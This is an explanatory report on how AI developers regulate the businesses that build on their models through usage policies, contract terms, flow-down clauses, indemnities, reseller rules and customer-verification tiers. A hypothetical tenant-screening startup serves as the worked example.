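# How AI developers regulate the companies that build on their models: usage policies, API terms and enforcement

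## In what sense does an AI developer regulate the companies that use its models?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train general-purpose AI models and let other businesses build products and internal tools on them. The companies that train and offer the models are called developers, and the businesses that build on them are called deployers. Developers set conditions on how deployers use the models. Most publish a usage policy (also called an acceptable use policy) that lists uses that are forbidden or allowed only under certain conditions, and make it binding by contract. They watch for violations and can suspend or end a deployer's access. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them American.

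### A tenant-screening tool and the parties behind it

Suppose a startup sells landlords a tool for choosing tenants. The tool reads rental applications, pay slips and references, and recommends whom to accept. The startup has never trained a model and instead uses Anthropic's model, Claude, through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers models from many developers. Anthropic is the developer and the startup is the deployer. AWS is an intermediary, a company through which others reach a developer's model. The landlords are the end users, the people who use the deployer's product. The rental applicants don't use the tool, but its recommendations may affect where they live.

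The startup has contracts with both AWS and Anthropic. The AWS customer agreement makes the startup responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its end users do. The startup has a contract with Anthropic even if nobody there has ever contacted the company. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells the Claude models on the service, and a customer who uses one accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, which include its usage policy. AWS and Anthropic also have an agreement with each other. Such partnership contracts often include use restrictions, but Klyman could not establish how far they alter the developer's published policy.

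Each landlord has a contract with the startup and usually none with Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic's terms on Bedrock allow it to suspend the startup if "any User" breaks the usage policy, so one landlord's violation could leave all the others without the tool. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats uses that affect access to housing as high-risk. It requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and it requires that the applicant be told AI played a part. But the applicant has no contract with any of the three companies, so an applicant who isn't told has no agreement with Anthropic under which to complain.

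The chain of contracts depends on how the startup gets its model. If it had chosen Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same service, AWS would have been the seller and Alibaba's licence would have applied as an additional term. If it had bought access directly from OpenAI, a single agreement would have covered everything. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let a customer build applications for its own end users, and they incorporate the usage policies by reference.

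The EU AI Act uses some of these words differently. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) explains that under the Act, a company that wraps someone else's model in a product and offers it under its own name is a "provider". The startup would therefore be a provider, and the landlord, who uses the AI system professionally, would be a "deployer".

### Where the model runs

The developer's power over the startup depends largely on where the model runs. With API access, the model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and the startup's software sends requests to it through a programming interface. Whoever runs the servers can examine the traffic, within the limits of privacy law and contract, and can also cut it off. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of the restrictions developers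 put in their terms, partly because developers probably hold no copyright in their models or the models' outputs. They add that the provider of a closed model hardly needs a court, since it can delete the startup's account.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. If the startup ran such a model on its own computers, the developer would not see its requests, could not cut off its access, and would have only a licence to rely on. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, therefore spreads responsibility for open models across the original developer, hosting services, adapters and the makers of applications. It acknowledges that a developer may have only lawsuits or community pressure to use against someone who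 breaks the licence. Qwen on Bedrock falls between the two arrangements, because AWS can stop serving its copy to the startup, but the startup can then download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports proposals for governments to use cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, which would verify customers, keep records and enforce rules on the state's behalf. It also reports the objection that capable open-weight models make such control partly obsolete, because their use no longer passes through a few cloud companies.

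### Five jobs of a regulator

In private regulation, a company rather than a state makes rules, inspects for compliance and punishes violations, using contracts and technical control. Its similarity to public regulation is easiest to see by comparing these functions one at a time.

| Job of a public regulator | Developer's instrument | In the tenant-screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Usage policy | Anthropic sets conditions for uses that affect access to housing |
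| Licensing | Approval for particular uses or capabilities | The startup accepts standard terms; Anthropic runs application programmes for fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| Inspection | Monitoring and requests for information | The startup must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about its identity and its use of the model |
| Punishment | Warning, slower service, suspension, termination | Anthropic may suspend access on a reasonable belief that the startup or a landlord has broken the policy |
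| Appeal | A form or message to the developer, then whatever the contract provides | The startup asks Anthropic to reconsider; an unresolved dispute goes to private arbitration |

A developer is better equipped than an agency in that it can build rules into its product, whereas a housing inspector arrives after a violation. Anthropic, for example, runs real-time safeguards that block some outputs as the model produces them. It tells customers that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

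How private this regulation is varies by country. Klyman notes that the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to the firms that integrate their models, but doesn't require them to prohibit any particular use or enforce the policies. In February 2024, Chinese regulators published a list of 31 safety risks that developers must guard against. The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek have included language from the list in their own usage policies, so those policies partly pass on public regulation.

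### Where the comparison breaks down

A housing authority gets its powers from a statute, and the legislature can take them back. AI developers such as Anthropic have no comparable public mandate. The image-generation company Midjourney acknowledged this in its 2023 terms, which said, "We are not a democracy." Klyman observes that developers write their policies without users or outside partners, and largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. Some developers have since consulted the public. Anthropic used the answers from a survey of Americans to adjust how one of its models behaves. But a company may ignore the results of such a survey, so the survey does not amount to a mandate.

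Henderson and Lemley object to what they call "private fiat" on similar grounds. They write that public regulation can be foolish but is at least subject to a political process. They also note that a developer could forbid its customers to produce some kinds of hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment may keep American lawmakers from restricting, if the developer's terms held up in court.

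People affected by an AI developer's rules have no right to a hearing. American federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, while Anthropic can change its Bedrock terms by posting a new version, which normally takes effect 30 days later. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 tools and found that the overwhelming majority gave the provider alone the right to change them at any time.

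European law imposes something like a duty of fair process on online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain their moderation rules, give reasons for decisions and respect users' fundamental rights. But Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* that model developers probably fall outside the Act, because it covers services that store what users provide, and here the model produces the content. Even if the Act did apply, it would mainly help the startup and the landlords, since the rejected applicant is not a party to the arrangement.

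The startup can also move its tool to another developer's model, perhaps without leaving Bedrock, or to open weights, whereas a landlord cannot opt out of housing law. Switching takes work, since the startup would have to test its recommendations again, and it helps only if the next developer's rules differ. Klyman found large differences between policies in 2024, but Edwards and colleagues suspected that a few powerful firms would go on imposing whatever clauses suited them. The option to leave protects a deployer from an unreasonable developer, but it also lets a careless deployer look for a lenient one. Partly for this reason, the Security Boulevard opinion piece *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) predicts that competition will gradually weaken such rules.

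Finally, a developer may compete with the businesses it regulates. Anthropic's Bedrock terms forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, and allow suspension for doing so, just as they do for breaching the usage policy. They also allow suspension if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, whether because of a legal or regulatory obstacle or for any other reason. A public regulator that closed a business for either reason would be abusing its power.

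### Regulator or supplier?

Legal scholars call rules of this kind private ordering, in which private parties govern their dealings through their own contracts, licences and policies, with legislation in the background. Edwards and colleagues applied the concept to AI after reading the terms of 13 generative AI services, including ChatGPT and Baidu's Ernie, between January and March 2023. Almost all the services gave users ownership of the outputs, and all of them left users with the risk of copyright infringement. They concluded that developers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social media companies had done, and that private ordering was probably the most significant form of governance these models had.

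They had less evidence about businesses. They wanted to study companies that build on other firms' models, such as the legal-AI company Harvey, but could not obtain its terms, which were a trade secret. They therefore inferred, reasonably, that small firms face the same imbalance of power as consumers. Later work takes a similar view. Newman and Sawicki argue that providers use their terms to settle open legal questions in their own favour before courts or legislatures reach them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) treats company terms as a layer of regulation alongside national and global rules, with gaps between the layers.

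Others see these policies as only a supplier's conditions of sale. TechTarget's *Business vs provider AI software restrictions to know* describes use restrictions as classic contract terms. Acceptable use policies are also much older than generative AI. Klyman's closest parallel is the 3D printer, which some public libraries forbid patrons to use for making untraceable guns or swastikas. Few people would call a library a regulator for that.

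The developer has obligations too. Under the Bedrock terms, Anthropic may not train its models on the startup's content and must defend the startup against certain intellectual-property claims, and the startup can leave at any time. Customers with lawyers can ask for more, whereas a government agency does not negotiate a statute with each firm it supervises. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) is a 59-page template contract written from the buyer's side, with fallback positions for when the vendor refuses. Some government customers can go further and negotiate the guardrails themselves, which Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes is possible under one flexible type of US government agreement.

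Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different customers. Developers offer standard agreements to individuals and small businesses, and negotiate only with the largest customers that have specific needs, according to *Contracting around AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A bank that negotiates its terms is making a contract in the everyday sense, while the tenant-screening startup accepts the standard terms. Some of those terms concern how a landlord must treat an applicant who is not a party to the agreement, and protecting outsiders from a transaction is a typical task of regulation. For deployers on standard terms, "private regulator" is therefore a fair description of the developer.

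Whether developers should have this power is a separate question. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that they should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, but would leave the final say over a particular business action to the organisation that takes it and answers for it. He argues that a developer knows the model but not the local law or the customer's obligations, and so has "authority without consequence". Wang is promoting his own method for recording and approving such actions, so his argument calls for some caution. It also fits the tenant-screening case badly. The startup and the landlord may face a lawsuit, but the applicant loses the flat and would have no more say under Wang's scheme than under Anthropic's.

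The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act treated the startup's position as a problem of unequal bargaining, and included an article against unfair terms that a developer of general-purpose AI imposes on a small company or startup. Edwards and colleagues record that the final text omits this article. The Act still lets the EU's AI Office draw up voluntary model contract terms for companies along the AI supply chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Office had not yet published any.

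## What do the usage policies require, and how do they bind companies further down the chain?

Anthropic's rewritten usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's, *Usage policies* (2026), on 20 November. Anthropic's is much longer, at 17 pages, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The policy opens with 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to everyone, containing 88 bullet points in total. It then sets requirements for high-risk uses and gives guidelines for chatbots, products for minors and software agents. OpenAI lists about 30 prohibitions under broad aims such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy", and adds rules about training other models.

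A shorter list of prohibited uses can be as strict as a longer one. OpenAI's single entry on "illicit activities, goods, or services" covers much of what Anthropic spells out in separate entries on drugs, counterfeits, trafficking and forged documents. But a detailed list is easier to check a product against before launch, because a deployer has to guess how the developer will interpret a general rule.

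Both companies forbid some uses outright, allow others on conditions, and reserve a few for customers they have approved.

### Forbidden uses

Both companies forbid the most serious harms, including sexual material involving children, the promotion of suicide, weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud and intimate images made without consent. Their policies differ on several ordinary lines of business.

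| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Allowed if it isn't deceptive | Forbidden, as is lobbying |
| Real-money gambling | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Sexually explicit material about adults | Forbidden | Forbidden only in some forms, such as sexual violence |
| Advising police whom to investigate or arrest | Forbidden | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Sustained, needless cruelty towards the model | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

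Anthropic has loosened its political rules in stages. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped a broad ban on lobbying and campaign material but kept bans on deception, disrupting elections and voter targeting. The 2026 version also drops the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo reports. A firm that writes tailored letters to voters for a candidate may therefore build on Claude if it is honest about who is sending them and follows the privacy rules, but the same work would break OpenAI's policy.

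Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also adds a section on deception. According to the update, the company had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It already forbade this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section combines them and names some practices that matter to marketing agencies, including fake reviews and networks of websites that pose as unrelated sources so that search engines and AI systems will repeat their claims. Anyone who builds or sells tools for such campaigns also breaks the policy.

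Some of Anthropic's bans have exceptions. Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent, including by analysing data collected earlier, but it allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. According to *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, workplace software that evaluates individual employees' messages must now satisfy the model's developer as well as data protection law and the works council.

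### Conditions for high-risk uses

Anthropic's most detailed conditions apply to what it calls a High-risk AI Recommendation, so a deployer first has to determine whether its product makes one. Anthropic lists 11 areas: legal matters, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. It defines each area by the acts it covers. Housing covers approving, denying or ranking an application to rent or buy, ending a tenancy, and starting an eviction or foreclosure. Employment includes setting shifts and pay as well as hiring and firing. The previous version had seven broader categories, according to Rijo, including automatically generated content for publication, which no longer counts as high-risk.

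The requirements don't apply to general information, such as an explanation of what a law says, as long as the model doesn't apply it to somebody's circumstances. They also don't apply when Claude helps a patient understand a diagnosis that a doctor has already given, or when it carries out a decision a person has made. Internal research and summaries are exempt too, unless they are themselves the recommendation. So Claude can summarise a loan file for a bank officer without meeting the requirements, but they apply if it recommends refusing the loan. The difference can be slight in practice, because a summary that emphasises three missed payments may persuade the officer as effectively as a recommendation would.

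If the product makes a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person must "meaningfully" review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. These requirements are meant to exclude employees who approve whatever appears on the screen, but Anthropic sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a record of the review.

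The person who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision must be clearly told that AI produced the recommendation. The notice need not name Claude or Anthropic, explain the recommendation, or offer a way to contest it, so a rejected job applicant could learn only that AI was involved.

Anthropic waives the human review for a few decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. An insurer could let Claude approve a claim in full without human review. If Claude recommended paying 80% of the claim, a person would have to review it first, because a partial approval doesn't count as wholly favourable. The exception makes sense if the review is meant to protect the individual, since an overpayment harms only the insurer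 or the public purse. The waiver covers only the review, and Anthropic warns that disclosure duties may still apply.

Anthropic requires a separate set of controls when Claude's output moves potentially harmful equipment without human approval. The six kinds of action it lists include steering vehicles where people may be present, applying dangerous force, giving a drug dose and running industrial processes. If a warehouse lets Claude drive a forklift, for example, a qualified person must be able to watch the forklift and stop it at any time. The forklift must halt, or hold a safe state, if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's service drops. Its speed limit and other safe bounds must come from its own controller or another device that doesn't depend on the model, so that a mistaken or manipulated output cannot override them. Household devices that can cause no more than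 discomfort are exempt, and so are plans or code that a qualified person checks before the equipment runs them.

OpenAI's counterpart is a single prohibition on the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It defines actions to include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. The areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's (housing, employment, credit, insurance, education, medicine and law) and add others, such as critical infrastructure and product safety components. OpenAI doesn't specify what the reviewer must know, and its usage policies contain no general duty to inform the person affected. It is stricter in that it has no exception for favourable decisions. A separate rule requires the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional when tools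 give tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that its high-risk requirements applied to outputs that consumers see and "not for business to business interactions". The current text has no such exemption. It covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and it protects the person the decision is about, who may never see the output. A company selling recruitment software to employers could reasonably have relied on the 2025 exemption but can't now. Anthropic describes most of its 2026 changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen reports the company's position that the high-risk duties are the same as before. That position is hard to accept for companies that sell to other businesses.

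### Uses that need approval

OpenAI once required approval far more widely than it does today. Its policy's changelog lists detailed case-by-case requirements in 2021 and a procedure called App Review in 2022. In October 2022 OpenAI let companies launch without waiting for approval if they complied with its policies. A month later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and announced that it would monitor for violations instead.

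The 2026 policy again requires OpenAI to review and approve national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, as well as platforms that give others direct access to its models. OpenAI may also exempt a particular partner from a ban, but only for the approved use and under the approved conditions. Customers approved through Anthropic's application programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences face fewer automatic blocks. Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions for some government customers. Both companies forbid customers to use outputs to train rival models without permission.

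### Other developers, and how far the rules differ

Other large developers have written shorter rules. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, was much like OpenAI's in forbidding automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in fields such as employment, housing and insurance, unless a human supervised them. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models prohibited discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in housing, credit and employment, but did not require human review. xAI's policy of January 2025 mainly required users to obey the law, avoid harming people or property, and respect the company's safeguards. The French company Mistral has released several open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

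Klyman's 2024 study counted 127 distinct use restrictions across 30 developers' policies. He warned that differences between policies could fragment the AI supply chain, because a product allowed on one model might be forbidden on another. Most of those policies have since changed, so the count is probably out of date, but fragmentation persists. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have different rules on politics and gambling.

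ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and uses a model to analyse them, reported 872 provisions across eight AI platforms in June 2026. That total includes clauses on fees, arbitration and ownership, so it can't be used to tell whether use restrictions have increased since Klyman's count.

### How the policy enters the contract

A usage policy has little force unless a contract refers to it. OpenAI's November 2023 Business Terms incorporated the usage policies by name, but those terms are now archived and no longer current. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* now lists the OpenAI Services Agreement for businesses and developers. In May 2026, ConductAtlas found that agreement on OpenAI's business terms page, updated on 1 December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026. OpenAI's data processing addendum, which has the same two dates, supplements the agreement.

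The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement bars customers from using the services in a way that violates "OpenAI Policies", a phrase that the older contract defined to include the usage policies. Because the contract refers to policies that OpenAI publishes separately, the company can change what a customer has agreed to without a new signature. Its latest changes, announced on 21 October 2026, applied 30 days later, while Anthropic gave its customers five weeks' notice.

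OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, so customers that negotiated their own permissions have some protection when the policies change. Customers on standard terms have to follow several documents at once. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, govern particular products and prevail wherever they conflict with the customer's main agreement.

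### Passing the rules down

Anthropic says its policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including customers of cloud providers and "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". But the landlords in the tenant-screening example usually have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic can block their requests, but without a contract it would struggle to sue them for breaking the policy.

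Developers deal with this by making the deployer answer for its users. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by people who use the model only through the customer's application. The customer also promises not to "permit" those people to break OpenAI's policies, which leaves the startup to decide how to control its landlords. A sensible startup will copy the relevant rules into its own terms and reserve the right to close a landlord's account. Otherwise, a landlord may put the startup in breach of its agreement with OpenAI, and the startup may have no contractual right to stop them.

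A flow-down clause goes further by requiring the customer to impose particular rules on its own users. The OpenAI Service Terms include one for Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, keep OpenAI's markers of its origin, and require their end users to do the same. Anthropic imposes a lighter duty for Claude for Work, which organisations buy for their staff. Its *Service Specific Terms* require the customer to tell users that the Usage Policy applies to them. A copy of Anthropic's commercial terms held by Carahsoft, a reseller to governments, also requires customers to warn users that factual statements in outputs may be false. An employer that gives such a warning has met its duty to inform, but it is still responsible for what its staff do with the account.

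The chain is longer if a property-management platform adds the startup's tool to its own software and sells the package to landlords. The rule about reviewing recommendations then binds the landlord by contract only if the startup imposes it on the platform and the platform imposes it on the landlord. If either company leaves it out, the startup is still answerable to Anthropic for a user it has no contract with, and would need to build the review step into the software.

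Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's policy binds customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock. Intermediaries may also republish the rules. Databricks, a data and AI platform, put a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), dated 29 October 2025, in its documentation. A deployer that still relied on that copy after 20 November 2026 would miss OpenAI's newer wording on high-stakes actions.

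Anthropic also holds whoever builds or deploys a software agent responsible for what the agent does through tools, browsers and connected systems. If the startup's agent emailed a rejection before the landlord had looked at the application, the startup would still be responsible, even if nobody had told the agent to send it.

### Who pays when someone sues

Most of these contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's costs when an outsider brings a claim. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to use that breaches the agreement, to the customer's own applications, or to customer content. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, require the customer to indemnify Anthropic against claims related to data the customer provides, or to use by the customer or its users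 that violates the Usage Policy or certain other terms.

The wording could matter a good deal to the startup. If a rejected applicant sued the landlord, the startup and the developer for discrimination, and everyone had followed the usage policy, OpenAI could still ask the startup to pay its costs, because the claim relates to the startup's application. Anthropic could not rely on a policy violation, though it might argue that the claim relates to the pay slips and references the startup submitted. Breaking the policy would weaken the startup's position with both developers and remove its best defence against having to pay Anthropic's costs.

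OpenAI's agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. A startup that spent $20,000 on the model could therefore owe far more than that for one lawsuit. A customer that breaks the rules on use also loses the usual protection from claims for indirect losses.

OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under its Service Terms, a customer loses this protection if it or its end users disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Customers therefore have a financial reason to leave OpenAI's filters on, even if OpenAI never checks.

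### The tenant-screening startup under both policies

The startup would have to change its tool in different ways depending on which model it used.

| Question | With Claude | With an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules on high-stakes uses apply if the landlord makes the final decision? | Yes, because the tool makes a recommendation | Only to steps that the tool carries out by itself |
| Who must review the result? | A person with relevant training or experience and the power to change it | A human, with no stated qualification |
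| Must the applicant learn that AI was involved? | Yes | The usage policies don't require it |
| Can the tool accept a tenant without review? | No | No |
| Can the model rate an applicant's trustworthiness? | Only with notice or consent | A ban on evaluating people by behaviour or traits may prevent it |

If the startup uses Claude, the requirements apply even when the landlord makes the final decision, because ranking an application is enough to trigger them. The landlord can be the reviewer if experienced enough to judge a rental application. A first-time landlord might not qualify, and then the startup would have to supply a reviewer or the landlord would have to use an agent. The applicant must be told about the AI, most simply through a notice in every decision letter the tool produces. Acceptances need review as well as rejections, because housing is not on the list of favourable decisions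 exempt from review. The omission is reasonable, since a landlord with one flat who accepts one applicant turns the others away.

A company can avoid these requirements by giving the model less to do. Anthropic excludes fixed rules and formulas where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. If Claude only copied the monthly income from each pay slip, and an ordinary program checked whether it was at least three times the rent, the requirements would probably not apply. The policy would then not entitle the applicant to notice or human review, even though a rigid income rule can exclude people just as unfairly as a model can.

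The startup would meet the rule on high-stakes actions more easily with an OpenAI model, because a human has reviewed the decision if the landlord reads each recommendation and decides. A version of the tool that sent rejections automatically would break the rule. OpenAI's usage policies would not require the notice to applicants, although the law where the flat is may require one.

OpenAI's privacy rules are a greater difficulty for a tenant-screening startup. They list evaluating or classifying individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling, among the things customers may "never" do. Read literally, this might rule out much of tenant screening. That reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions, which names housing and allows automation there with human review. The EU AI Act has a similar ban on social scoring, but only where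 the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context. OpenAI's wording has no such limits. A startup that asked the model to judge from a former landlord's reference whether an applicant seems reliable would run a real risk of breaking the rule, even if it told the applicant. Anthropic allows the same practice with notice or consent, unless the ratings discriminate on grounds such as race or religion.

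A tenant-screening startup moving from Claude to an OpenAI model might drop its notice to applicants and have to remove its reliability score. One moving the other way would have to add the notice and check its reviewers' experience. With either model, the startup would depend on landlords to review applications properly. It can make them open an application and write a reason before the tool lets them send a decision, but a landlord in a hurry can type "fine" every time. Both developers' terms hold the startup responsible for how that landlord uses the tool.

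## Who may use or resell a model, and who needs approval first?

A business can now open an account with OpenAI, accept the terms and launch a product built on one of its models without prior approval. In 2021, it had to describe the product to OpenAI and wait for permission.

### From approving every product to approving the sellers of access

OpenAI lists these changes in a changelog at the end of its usage policies. For most of 2021 it called the document "Use case guidelines" and sorted products into those it almost always approved and those it disallowed. In February 2021 it clarified that it would not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for judging products case by case. The tenant-screening startup would have had to submit its tool and wait for OpenAI's answer before launching.

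Review before launch can stop a bad product before anyone uses it, and it gives the deployer a definite answer. But it takes staff time for every product, and the queue grows with the number of customers. OpenAI relaxed its review system in steps. In June 2022 it sorted applications into categories with set requirements, so a company could see in advance what OpenAI would expect. It ended the wait for approval that October, and on 9 November it replaced registration with monitoring.

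OpenAI gives no reasons in the changelog, but the trade-offs are fairly clear. Deployers could launch at once, and OpenAI could take on many more of them without hiring more reviewers. But OpenAI no longer had a register of what people were building, so it had to spot harmful products from their traffic or from complaints. Deployers also lost some certainty. A startup that had passed review knew that OpenAI accepted its product, whereas one that launches without review may learn that it has broken a rule after hundreds of landlords depend on its tool. OpenAI made up for some of that lost certainty in February 2023, when it added more specific guidance on high-risk industries.

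Developers can't monitor usage well when they can't tell whose traffic they are looking at. If a company sells access to thousands of customers through one account, OpenAI may see only a single customer with very mixed usage. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has therefore required such services to get prior approval. This requirement is much narrower than the one in 2021, because it applies to companies that sell access and not to ordinary products.

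### Routers, gateways and resellers

The new rule covers any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A router offers models from many developers through one interface and sends each request to one model, often chosen by price or by the difficulty of the request. A gateway sits between a company's software and the models it uses, and handles tasks such as logins, spending limits and request logs.

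An approved intermediary takes over part of the developer's enforcement work. EconoTimes reports that the intermediary must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected abuse and deal with any problems, and enforce the rules consistently on every service it runs. Presumably, a customer blocked on one of a router's services should not be able to continue through another. OpenAI says it aims to keep safeguards consistent however people reach its models. A router's customer may therefore face enforcement by both companies, and the router may be the only one that knows the customer's name.

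An application doesn't need approval just because it uses an OpenAI model in its features, though the rest of the policy still applies. The tenant-screening startup therefore doesn't need approval, because landlords use its screening tool and never prompt the model themselves. The startup might need approval if it added a chat window where landlords could ask a GPT model anything. The window would be a product feature, but it would also come close to direct access, and OpenAI's policy does not define "directly". A gateway that a company runs only for its own staff probably doesn't need approval, because employees are not third parties. The policy gives no criteria for approving an intermediary and no deadline for a decision.

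Anthropic sells through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and forbids everyone else to "resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means". The ban explicitly covers services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the request. A subscription is meant for one person's ordinary use, usually at a fixed monthly price. A service that runs its customers' requests through subscriptions can undercut the official API price, and it hides those customers from Anthropic. *Legal and compliance* limits subscription log-ins to ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications and reserves the company's right to enforce that limit without prior notice.

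A deployer that buys from an unauthorised reseller has no agreement with the developer, so it can't rely on the developer's promises about intellectual-property claims or about training on customer data. It would also lose access to the model immediately if the developer closed the reseller's accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't state in their usage policies how many unauthorised resellers they have found, so the size of the trade is hard to judge. On a related problem, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that rivals who copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, a practice called distillation, often do so on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts.

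### Where a customer is and who owns it

Anthropic serves customers only in the places listed in its Supported Regions Policy. Customers may not use Claude in breach of that policy or help others, including their own end users, to do so. The startup therefore has to know roughly where its landlords are. If it sold the tool to a landlord in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, it would break the usage policy even if its own office were in a supported place.

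Companies can easily get round limits based only on location by using a foreign subsidiary. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its limits to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates and whatever it does, so a Singapore firm with a harmless product and a Chinese parent can't use Anthropic's models. Such limits also keep out some of Anthropic's rivals. Governments can impose limits too. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted access by nationality.

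Developers ask ordinary businesses little about their identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic's revised rules on identity checks cover consumers but not customers on its Team, Enterprise or API plans. Depending on the method, Anthropic may store a scan of a consumer's identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's face. Consumers can refuse, but Techzine found it unclear what would happen if they did. It suggested that the checks might also help against distillation by foreign competitors. If so, the exemption for API customers is a large gap, although Anthropic can still question those customers under their contracts.

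### Fewer blocks for verified customers

Developers check identity much more closely when a customer wants a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable, but Mythos is for vetted customers. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

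The difference matters most to people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Fable 5.1 will search software for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's safeguards send requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) to a less capable Opus model. They also redirect requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and for life sciences research and development. Anthropic has tried to make the safeguards more precise. It expected users of its coding tool to meet about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5, and its biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic doesn't give the baseline rate for either figure. Part of the 60% reduction comes from letting Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do.

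Security professionals still hindered by these safeguards can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In October, the program replaced its single level of access with three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
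| What applicants must show | Identity, a description of the work, basic security controls | Stricter controls and evidence of a genuine testing team | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier still blocks |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

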